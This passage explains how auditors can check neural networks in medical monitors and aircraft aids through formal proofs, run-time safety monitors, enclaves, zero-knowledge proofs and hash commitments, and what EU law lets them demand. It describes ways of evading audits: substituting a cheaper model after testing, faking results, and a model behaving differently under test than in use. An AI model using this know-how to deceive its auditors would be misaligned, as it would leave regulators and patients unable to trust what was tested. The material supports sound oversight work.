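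The test also covers only the conditions that someone thought to list, such as haze. Some airfields have a taxiway parallel to the runway. If the maker did not include parallel taxiways in its parameters, it will count no boxes for them and may have no pictures of them. All ten networks could then line up with the taxiway, and the file would still look complete, as the pump maker's did when nobody had thought of a bouncing key. A pilott who has landed at such an airfield might notice the omission by reading the list of parameters, which takes an hour and doesn't require access to the weights.

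## Proving limits on the network or on the system around it

Tests and development records cover the conditions that somebody thought to list, but a proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs nobody tried. An auditor who has the weights can try to prove a limit on the network's own output. If she doesn't have them, she can examine the ordinary software around the network and try to prove that it keeps the whole system within a limit whatever the network does.

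### A proof with two hidden units

Formal verification of a network starts with a property of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that region". The toy network that predicts falls in blood pressure is small enough to verify by hand. It warned about a patient whose pressure had dropped from 90 to 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in a minute, because its score of 0.909 was above the threshold of 0.8. Suppose a badly adjusted sensor adds the same error to both readings. The auditor wants to prove that the monitor still warns about this patient for every error between −5 and +5 mmHg.

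If e is the error divided by 100, like the pressures, the network's formulas for this patient become

h₁ = f(0.37 − 1.5e)

h₂ = f(0.23 + 0.5e)

score = 0.9h₁ + 1.2h₂ + 0.3

The auditor passes a whole interval through these formulas instead of a single number. As e runs from −0.05 to 0.05, h₁ stays between 0.295 and 0.445, and h₂ between 0.205 and 0.255. The score cannot be lower than it would be with both units at their minimum:

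0.9 × 0.295 + 1.2 × 0.205 + 0.3 = 0.8115

That is above 0.8, so the monitor warns for every error in the range, and nobody has to test 3.7 or 4.99 separately.

With a wider range of ±6, the minimums become 0.28 and 0.20, and the bound drops to 0.792, which is below the threshold. The answer is then "unknown", because the bound is too loose to show whether the monitor would miss the fall. The first unit is lowest when the error is +6 and the second when it is −6. One sensor cannot make both errors at once, but the interval method combines the two minimums as if it could.

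The auditor can tighten the bound by splitting the range. The score is at least 0.828 for errors from 0 to 6 and at least 0.873 for errors from −6 to 0, so the monitor always warns. Verification tools make such splits automatically, and they also split on whether a hidden unit's output is zero or positive.

If the sensor error can be up to 15 in either direction, the property is false, because a reading 15 too high gives a score of 0.7965 and the monitor stays silent. A tool that finds this case returns it as a counterexample, which anyone with query access can check. The proof, however, required the weights, since the 1.5 and the 0.5 come from them.

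### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known networks in this field came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that works out how a drone should turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn gently or sharply to the left or right. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

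In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones.

Katz and colleagues' program searches for an input that violates a property, and the property holds if no such input exists. Each network has 300 hidden units, so checking every combination of "zero" and "above zero" would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The program temporarily allows values that violate the units' formulas, corrects them one at a time, and considers the two cases separately only for units that need repeated correction. After it had done this for about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values often determined which case applied to the rest. This is not guaranteed to happen, because Katz and colleagues also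 proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

They tried to prove ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never output the advice to carry on when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another property was that the score for carrying on stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and slower. They proved this for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

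Two properties failed. One required that if the drone is well above or below the other aircraft and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or advise the drone to carry on. The program found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The other failure, in 35 networks, came from a fault in the property, which required that carrying on never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an instruction to turn they sometimes scored carrying on worst. The researchers judged this acceptable, which they could not have determined from the mathematics.

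None of these proofs shows that two aircraft would avoid colliding. Proving that would require combining the networks with a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### What verification tools can handle now

Tools have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 of them on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each. Some of those problems had originally taken days to solve, and runs on others never finished.

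| Problem set | Weights and offsets per network | Numbers in the input | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small photographs of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
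| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200, or possibly all |

Verifiers can probably prove properties of the bedside monitor's network, which has some hundreds of thousands of weights and 2,000 inputs. The landing aid's images are much larger than any in the table, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG-16 problems. Nobody proved any property of the traffic sign networks. Difficulty also depends on the kind of network and on how large a region of inputs the property covers.

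The last row is uncertain because a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, and the problem set can't show whether they are correct. The people who set the problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that answered "it holds" every time would have got a perfect score.

Verification tools, like other software, have bugs. The competition judges penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They penalised none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its makers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. An auditor should therefore run a second tool, or ask for a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require such proofs from competitors.

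One competitor, SobolBox, used only queries. It tried many inputs, looked for the highest and lowest outputs, and answered "it holds" if those stayed within the limit. On ACAS Xu it solved 157 of the 186 problems without a penalty. But its developer calls the "it holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound", since the true extremes may lie beyond the ones the search found. So queries can support a good guess about a small network, but not a proof.

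Even a correct proof may not apply to the installed model. Ladner and colleagues explain that many methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real processors round their results. The first toy proof had a margin of 0.0115, so it holds only if rounding changes the score by less than that. If the supplier reduces the precision of the weights to fit a small processor, someone has to repeat the proof with the new weights.

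### "This image contains a runway"

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead" as a few ranges. The landing aid's input is an image of a million pixels, and nobody can write down pixel ranges that include every picture of a runway and exclude everything else. Its main requirement, that the estimate be within two metres for every image of a runway in daylight, therefore cannot be stated in a form the tools can use.

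Researchers prove narrower properties instead. They take one photograph, allow every pixel to change slightly, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. In the vision transformer problems, each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. A low sun on a wet runway changes large parts of the picture by far more.

In the taxiing problems, one network steers the aircraft using pictures that a second network generates. The second network takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline and two for variations in the scene. The researchers joined the two and verified them as a single network, so they could state the property in terms of position. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. But such a proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate. If that network was trained on photographs without a parallel taxiway, the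 proof doesn't cover scenes with one.

A tool could also propose the property to be proved. Brat's NASA slides, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describe a tool called Prophecy that infers a region of inputs where a network seems always to behave in a certain way, then tries to prove that it does. An engineer still has to decide whether that region is relevant to landing an aircraft.

Some of the bedside monitor's requirements fit the tools well. For example, lowering the current pressure while everything else stays the same should never lower the score. In the toy network, an auditor can prove this for every input from the signs of the weights. The current pressure has a negative weight in both hidden units, and both output weights are positive, so lowering the pressure cannot lower the score. The aircraft part problems, which Collins Aerospace supplied, include similar properties.

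The requirement "the monitor warns before every dangerous fall" does not correspond to any region of inputs, because two patients could produce the same 2,000 readings and only one of them might go on to have a fall.

### Letting simpler software overrule the network

The second route limits what the network can do without proving anything about the network itself. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes it. ASTM International published the standard for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. A complex function, such as a network, does the normal work. A simpler safety monitor tracks the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the aircraft is about to cross a limit.

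The US Air Force's F-16s have a system of this type that guards against the pilot's errors. If the computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has saved several pilots who had passed out.

Suppose the landing aid steers the autopilot, and the recovery function is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. The safety monitor takes the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver and the runway's position from a database. It starts a go-around if

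d + 5 + 2v > 30

where d is the measured distance from the centreline in metres and v is the speed away from it in metres per second. The 5 allows for error in the satellite position, the 2 is how many seconds the go-around needs to stop the drift, and 30 is the limit in metres. An aircraft 12 metres off the centreline and drifting at 4 metres per second gives 25, so the network keeps control. At 7 metres per second the total is 31 and the aircraft climbs away, although it is still well inside the limit. The switch should not give control back to the network during the same approach, or the two might take turns every second.

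The safety monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. In the taxiing system that Pai analyses, the aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second and the detector must work from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres at top speed, and braking takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the detector to find the sign and raise the alert.

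With the rule in place, an auditor can try to prove that the aircraft stays within 30 metres of the centreline until it touches down or climbs away. The proof would hold for any network, even one with a hidden backdoor, so she doesn't need the weights, but she does need the safety monitor's code and evidence for the values 5 and 2.

Many hospital infusion pumps store dose limits for each drug, and a nurse can override a "soft" limit but not a "hard" one. Suppose a network adjusts the infusion rate of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a few lines of ordinary code impose a hard limit by reducing any rate above 10 millilitres an hour to 10. An auditor who reads those lines can prove that the software never commands a higher rate, whatever the network outputs.

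That limit protects the patient only if 10 is the right value. If the pharmacy sends the drug at twice the usual concentration, the pump can deliver twice the intended maximum. Returning to the last rate a nurse set and sounding an alarm to call the nurse is a better fallback than stopping the pump, because the blood pressure of a patient who depends on the drug can collapse within minutes without it.

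These parts need full verification, to the software level that the worst failure demands.

| Part | In the landing aid | In the drug pump | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of information | Satellite receiver and runway database | Drug, concentration and patient's weight | They are accurate enough, and the system detects their loss |
| Safety monitor and switch | The 30-metre rule | The limit of 10 millilitres an hour | The rule is right and the code follows it |
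| Recovery function | Go-around | Last rate a nurse set, with an alarm | It is safe from every state in which the switch can choose it |
| Separation | Separate processor or protected memory | The same | The network cannot delay, block or overwrite the other parts |

The network is not in this table, but its maker still has to test it. If it drifts so often that one approach in 20 ends in a go-around, pilots will stop using it, and each extra go-around adds some risk.

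### When there is nothing to switch to

The runway network suits this approach fairly well. If it mistook a parallel taxiway 100 metres away for the runway, the safety monitor would start a go-around as the aircraft lined up with the wrong strip, even if nobody at the company had thought about taxiways.

The aircraft can still need the network even when the satellite receiver is good enough to check it, because the check can be much coarser than the estimate. A receiver accurate to five metres can detect a 100-metre error, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the network meets its two-metre requirement.

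Without a second source of position, the safety monitor can check position estimates only for implausible values, such as a sideways jump of 40 metres in a tenth of a second. This check is weak because, as Pai points out, a network with fixed weights always gives the same wrong answer to the same input. A run of similar images could therefore produce a steady, plausible error. The monitor could also try to recognise images unlike the training data. Brat describes test sets that differ increasingly from the training images, which show how far conditions can change before a network's performance drops.

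The bedside monitor is much harder to protect. When its network misses a fall, the score might be 0.1, the same as for a patient in no danger. To recognise the mistake, the checking software would have to predict the fall itself. It has no safe fallback either, because if it warned in every uncertain case, the nurses would soon ignore it. The ordinary alarm at 65 limits the harm, but it sounds too late to give the ten minutes' notice. Pai's sign detector has the same weakness, because the crew won't know it has missed a sign unless they spot the sign themselves.

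Simple monitoring software can deal with some of the network's misses. If the sensor comes loose, the software can display "prediction unavailable" so that the nurse can check the patient more often. It can also warn whenever the pressure has dropped by 20 millimetres of mercury in five minutes, whatever the network's score. For less obvious falls in pressure, proving limits on the network itself may help more. An auditor with the weights could take 100 recorded falls and try to prove that the network warns for every signal within 2 millimetres of mercury of each recording. The proof would cover only falls very similar to the recorded ones, but monitoring software cannot detect failures of this kind.

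### Failures shared by the network and its monitor

A safety monitor is useful only if it still works when the network fails. On the first Ariane 5, the backup guidance unit ran the same program as the main one, and the same oversized value shut down the backup a fraction of a second before the main unit. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, but the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off warnings that confused them.

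Even a small overlap between the causes of network errors and safety monitor failures matters. Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 approaches and the safety monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million approaches. If 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also disables the safety monitor, one gets through about once in 100,000 approaches. Improving the safety monitor's code would hardly change that figure.

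An auditor can look for shared causes of failure in the design documents, without the weights. She lists everything each part depends on, such as power, processor, clock, sensors and databases, and looks for items that appear more than once. Then she can cut the power to the network's processor or cover the camera in a simulator, and see whether the go-around still starts.

The development records can show some of the causes that would make the network and the safety monitor fail together. For example, the maker may have used the same runway database to label distances in the training images and to run the safety monitor. If the database places one runway 15 metres too far to the left, the network may learn the wrong centreline there, and the safety monitor will not detect the error. Test flights scored against that database would appear accurate, but a surveyor at the airfield could find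 the mistake in a morning.

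## Inspecting a model that stays with its maker

Many checks on a network, including any proof about its output, require its weights. The supplier of the bedside monitor's network has good reasons to refuse an auditor a copy. A competitor who got the weights could sell the same network, and an attacker could use them to search for signals that suppress a warning. But the auditor needs only the results of calculations on the weights, and she can get those while the weights stay with the supplier.

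### On the maker's premises and computers

The simplest way to inspect such a model is to visit the supplier, as NASA's engineers did when they read Toyota's code in offices that Toyota controlled. The auditor would sit at one of the supplier's computers, run her recordings through the network and calculate which readings affect each score. If she may take away only her notes, the network's several hundred thousand weights stay with the supplier. The calculations take minutes on such a small network, so most of the cost is people's time. She would have to visit again for each new version.

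The auditor sees the results herself, but she has to take the supplier's word that the model file she inspects is the one in its product and that nobody has altered the analysis software. She also depends on the supplier for her tools, her hours of access and an engineer who can explain odd results.

With a remote interface, the auditor doesn't have to travel to the supplier. The auditor sends a pressure signal, and the supplier's server returns the score with some of the network's internal values. The supplier has to choose those values carefully, because the weights can be worked out from them. In the toy network, the first hidden unit's total, before the function f, is −2.1a + 0.6b + 1.3. If the interface returns that total, three queries are enough to find all three numbers. With both inputs at 0, the total is 1.3, which is the offset. Setting b to 1 raises it to 1.9, so the weight on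 b is 0.6. Setting a to 0.1 with b back at 0 gives 1.09, so the weight on a is −2.1. The first layer of the monitor's network has 2,000 inputs, so the same method would find all 128,064 of its weights and offsets in 2,001 queries. The supplier can limit the number of queries or round the values, but that also limits what the auditor can find out.

The supplier sees every recording the auditor sends and could use them to tune the next version. It could also return the answer to an easier recording instead. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that internal values help an auditor detect this substitution, but not reliably.

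The auditor can instead write a program, such as a search for small changes that suppress a warning, and have the supplier run it next to the weights. This suits calculations that would take millions of queries. The supplier will worry that the program's results might conceal the weights, since a network with 200,000 weights of four bytes each fits into 800 kilobytes, about the size of a detailed chart. It will therefore want to read the program first and allow only a few numbers out. But the supplier then learns what the test is, and it can also make up the result. If the program reports a signal that suppresses a warning, the auditor can confirm that on a monitor she has bought, but she has no such check if it reports finding nothing.

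### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot read. In a process called remote attestation, the chip uses a secret key it holds to sign a statement of what software the enclave started with. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted execution environments to let an auditor and a maker who distrust each other run a test together.

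1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a measurement of the software together with the public key.
2. The auditor and the maker check the signature, and compare the measurement with that of software they have inspected.
3. The auditor encrypts her test program and data, and the maker encrypts the weights, so that only this enclave can open them.
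4. The enclave computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of everything it received. It runs the test and releases one combined result.
5. It publishes a signed record that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the data to that result.

The record proves that a particular file got a particular score on a particular test. The maker never sees the test data, and the auditor never sees the weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that people who use the model afterwards might still extract information by querying it.

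Both sides have to trust the company that made the hardware, which was Amazon in this prototype. Researchers have broken into enclaves before, and *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the security guarantees may not always hold in practice. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors, so each party can choose which record to believe. But then one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the test data.

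The researchers tested Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, reduced to four bits per weight. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and 202 on a graphics processor running the model at 16 bits. The enclave itself therefore reduced speed by about 10%, and nearly all of the slowdown came from having no graphics processor. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The researchers expect that newer secure graphics processors could cut the overhead to about a factor of five.

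The monitor's network is tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-3.1. If running time scales with the number of weights, an enclave could run 500 recordings in well under a second, and exchanging keys would take longer than running the network.

### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the maker show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, here the model's weights. The maker first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model on the auditor's input and returns the output with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the maker's computers.

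These systems rely on random checks. Suppose the supplier claims that the toy network's two hidden totals are 0.37 and 0.23. The checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 8, and checks only whether 5 times the first total plus 8 times the second gives the right sum. If only one total is wrong, the sum will be wrong too. Two errors could cancel, but the supplier can arrange that only if it knows both random numbers in advance. With two totals this saves no work, but one combined check can replace thousands of separate ones. Proof systems add cryptography that lets the checker do something similar without seeing the weights.

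The technique has recently become fast enough for large models. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system for models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes measurements of an older system, zkLLM.

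| System | Weights in the model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 58.8 seconds for the next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 17 to 21 seconds |

Merbaum and colleagues cite the FlashProve time for a single request. The prototype reaches about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights, which is done once per model, took about 39 minutes, and that proving took about 72 to 94 times as much graphics processor time as running the model normally. These are Anthropic's own measurements.

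The closest figure for a network as small as the monitor's comes from a preprint summarised in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A proof took 2.2 seconds per image on one processor core, for an image network with 15.2 million weights. The preprint had not been peer reviewed and did not describe its experimental setup. At that speed, the supplier could prove the scores for 500 recordings in about 18 minutes. But the supplier would have to see the recordings, so the auditor could not reuse them as a hidden test. An enclave would keep them secret.

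The proofs can also leak information about the model. FlashProve hides the weights but not the network's structure, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. A method in *Towards Verifiable AI* uses less computation, and its proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, because it examines only a sample of the calculation. However, it accepts answers on weaker evidence, and its proofs include the weights along the sampled path.

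These systems also work with whole numbers, while language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A proof about one version therefore doesn't cover the other. This matters less for the monitor, because small devices often use whole-number arithmetic and the supplier could install the same version it makes proofs for.

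### Committing to one model

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs both tie a result to a particular file. The auditor can then use a cryptographic hash to check whether that file is the one installed in the bedside monitor. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The sequence for the monitor could go like this, with invented dates and a shortened hash.

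1. On 1 March the supplier publishes 7c41…, the hash of the network it will install.
2. On 10 March the auditor tests the network in an enclave, which computes the hash of the file it has loaded and also gets 7c41….
3. On 20 March she publishes her report that 7c41… caught 450 of 500 dangerous falls.
4. On 2 May a hospital sends one of its monitors a random number. A security chip in the monitor, which measures the software as it starts, signs a reply containing 7c41… and the random number.
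5. The hospital compares the reply with the report.

The supplier publishes the hash first so that it cannot pick a version after seeing the test. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply. The monitor needs the security chip because its ordinary firmware could store the audited file, report that file's hash and run a different file. If the monitor has no security chip, the auditor can try to extract the firmware and compute the hash herself.

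The runtime program also needs a published hash, because it contains the warning threshold. If the manufacturer raised that threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 to reduce false warnings, the toy network's patient, with a score of 0.909, would no longer get a warning, but the hash of the weights would still match.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA store the network's weights separately from the software code, in a data file with a checksum that the aircraft computer verifies when it powers on. They can retrain the network without changing the code or its records, so the network may have changed even if the software version has not. A simple checksum is also meant to catch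 accidental damage, not substitution. If it only added up the weights, for example, someone could raise one by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1 without changing the checksum.

### The same weights with different outputs

Two devices can hold identical weights and still give different answers, because the steps that prepare a trained network for a device can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Engineers convert the network into a neutral file format, generate source code from that, and compile the code for a processor. The file's hash usually changes during this process, even if the behaviour does not.

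Rounding is a common cause of differences in output. Suppose a processor works to three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Valot and colleagues had this problem with the helicopter network. They required the installed version to give exactly the same output as the trained one on every test input. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met this requirement. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions that round only once. A stricter compiler setting restored the exact match.

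An exact match is hard to achieve with every processor and compiler. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser test that allows small differences as long as the installed network still meets every requirement the trained one met. For the landing aid, suppose the estimated distance from the centreline may be wrong by at most 2 metres, and the trained network's worst error on the test images is 1.7 metres. If the installed network never differs from the trained one by more than 0.3 metres on those images, its error on them cannot exceed 2 metres. The maker calculates such a margin for each performance measure and uses the smallest.

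In an earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator, the smallest margin was 0.008 on the scale of the network's output. The researchers compared several number formats on 4,288 test samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an aircraft processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
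| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, standard (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, truncated (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Only one of the two 16-bit floating-point formats passed, although both take up the same space, so an auditor should ask for the exact format. The 14-bit format failed on a second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, so a result for one network does not carry over to another.

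The auditor can make this comparison without knowing the right answers, by running unlabelled signals through both versions and looking for differences. But another input could produce a larger difference than any in the test set. The researchers did not prove that the margin always holds, and left that to later work.

The compiler is another difficulty for aviation, which requires tracing each step from the design to the machine code. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, explain that TVM, a common compiler for neural networks, transforms the calculation so many times that its output is hard to trace. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection. So far they have shown it on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, running in a simulator.

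Schnabl and colleagues also let an enclave reduce a model's precision and sign a record that the small version came from the large one. The record does not show that the two behave alike, so an audit of the small model is not enough to justify deploying the large one, although Schnabl and colleagues suggest it could be. On a test of general knowledge, their four-bit model scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the models could take in. For the bedside monitor, the auditor should test the version that the manufacturer will install.

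### An update at two in the morning

Suppose the monitor's manufacturer sends an update over the hospital's network at night. Of 40 monitors, 37 install it and three are switched off. In the morning, those 37 report the hash b209… and the other three report 7c41…. The auditor's result of 450 falls out of 500 now applies only to the three beds whose monitors still report the old hash. If the monitors reported only a version label such as "4.1", the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer to have changed the label.

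How much the auditor has to repeat depends on what the update changed. If the supplier retrained the network, she needs a new test on recordings it has not seen, even if the regulator has permitted such updates in advance. If the manufacturer only recompiled the runtime program, she can compare the old and new scores on her stored recordings and check that the differences stay within the margin. If it only redesigned the screen, she has nothing to repeat. She can tell these cases apart only if the manufacturer publishes separate hashes for the weights, the runtime program and the rest of the firmware, because a single hash for everything would change in all three.

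The monitor also needs a rule for handling an unaudited network. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave will not run a model whose hash does not match the audited model's. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but an intensive care monitor that shuts down leaves the patient without any alarm. The monitor could instead keep running the last audited network until a report on the new one appears. Failing that, it could switch off the predictions, notify the nurse, and leave the ordinary alarm at 65 running.

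### A different model for the audit

Suppose the supplier has one network that catches 93% of dangerous falls and a cheaper one that catches 85%. It gives the auditor the first and installs the second. During a visit or through a remote interface, she would see good results and have no reason for suspicion. An enclave would sign an accurate record of the test and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, but both would be for the wrong network. The auditor can detect the substitution when a monitor in a hospital reports a hash that does not match the tested network's.

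The auditor can also buy a monitor and play it the same 500 recordings. She should expect about 465 warnings from the better network and 425 from the cheaper one. If she can also read the scores, she can compare them recording by recording, which would reveal a much smaller difference. But if none of her recordings came from patients with irregular heartbeats, she could still miss a substitute that behaves differently only for those patients.

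The language model that writes the monitor's overnight summaries runs on another company's servers, and nobody can buy a copy. Help Net Security points out that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider is serving. *TOPLOC* describes a lightweight check that records a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, even across different hardware. Whoever runs the check needs a copy of the model, so it would suit a regulator that holds one better than it would suit a hospital.

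With zero-knowledge proofs, the hospital would not need a copy of the model. It could limit the number of proofs by waiting until the provider has delivered the summaries, then asking for proofs of a random sample. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of summaries, a sample of 100 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version of the model for this to work, and FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which may be too few for a night's record.

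Confirming the model's identity does not help if the model behaves differently during testing than in use. Volkswagen's cars ran the same firmware in the laboratory and on the road, so the firmware hashes would have matched.

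## Legal powers to demand code, data and weights

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are useful only if the supplier agrees to use them. If it refuses, an auditor has to rely on her legal rights, which depend on who she is and which product she is examining.

| Auditor | Training data | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body assessing the bedside monitor | Full access where relevant | Not named | As a last resort |
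| National authority investigating the monitor | Full access where relevant | As a last resort | Not named, but it can demand embedded software if necessary |
| European Commission evaluating a general-purpose model | Information about the data | By formal decision | By formal decision |
| FDA inspecting the monitor's maker | Records the maker must keep | Not named | Not named |
| FAA or EASA certifying the landing aid | Whatever it needs to judge compliance | The same | The same, though no rule names them |
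| Independent researcher | No right | No right | No right, though she may be able to extract them |

Apart from the power over embedded software, the first two rows describe rules that will not affect medical devices until August 2028.

### What a notified body can ask for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. A learned component in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment under one of the laws the Act lists. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes components used solely for convenience or assistance unrelated to safety, but includes any whose failure would endanger health.

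The network that predicts drops in blood pressure clearly qualifies. The language model that writes the monitor's overnight summary is a harder case, because a nurse might check the patient less often if the summary leaves out the worst drop of the night.

Points 4.3 to 4.5 of the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the online text of an annex to the Act, set out the access rules for notified bodies as a sequence.

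1. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. It can require the company to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
3. It can request the "training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, which means the weights. It has to give reasons and show that it needs them to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient.

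For the monitor, the notified body could check whether any patient's recordings appear in both the training and the test data, then run 500 of its own recordings through the device. It would ask for the weights only if these checks left an important question unanswered. Trade secret law would still apply then. Annex VII also does not define "access", so the supplier might offer an afternoon's use of the model on one of its own computers when the notified body wants a copy it can retrain.

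Under Article 43(3) of the Act, the monitor's maker follows the usual assessment under medical device law, and the notified body adds the AI requirements to it. The article applies only part of the Annex VII procedure, including the three points on access and a paragraph that requires retraining if the training data were inadequate.

The Omnibus added the points on quality management and continuing surveillance, so the notified body can visit the premises where the AI system is designed, developed and tested, and run further tests during its periodic audits. This could matter a lot for a bought-in network, because those premises belong to the supplier. The European Parliament and Council, however, call the change a technical correction.

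The Act treats the monitor's manufacturer as the provider of the network it sells under its own name, so the manufacturer must arrange this access. Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with its supplier on the information, technical access and help it needs, and the Omnibus introduced fines for breaking that rule. A manufacturer that holds only a compiled library would be wise to negotiate access to the weights before signing the agreement.

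Notified bodies also need new expertise. Those already designated for medical devices can assess AI systems if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Their designations will distinguish between types of AI, so a body competent to assess networks that analyse images may not be designated for networks that analyse pressure signals.

### What a national authority can ask for

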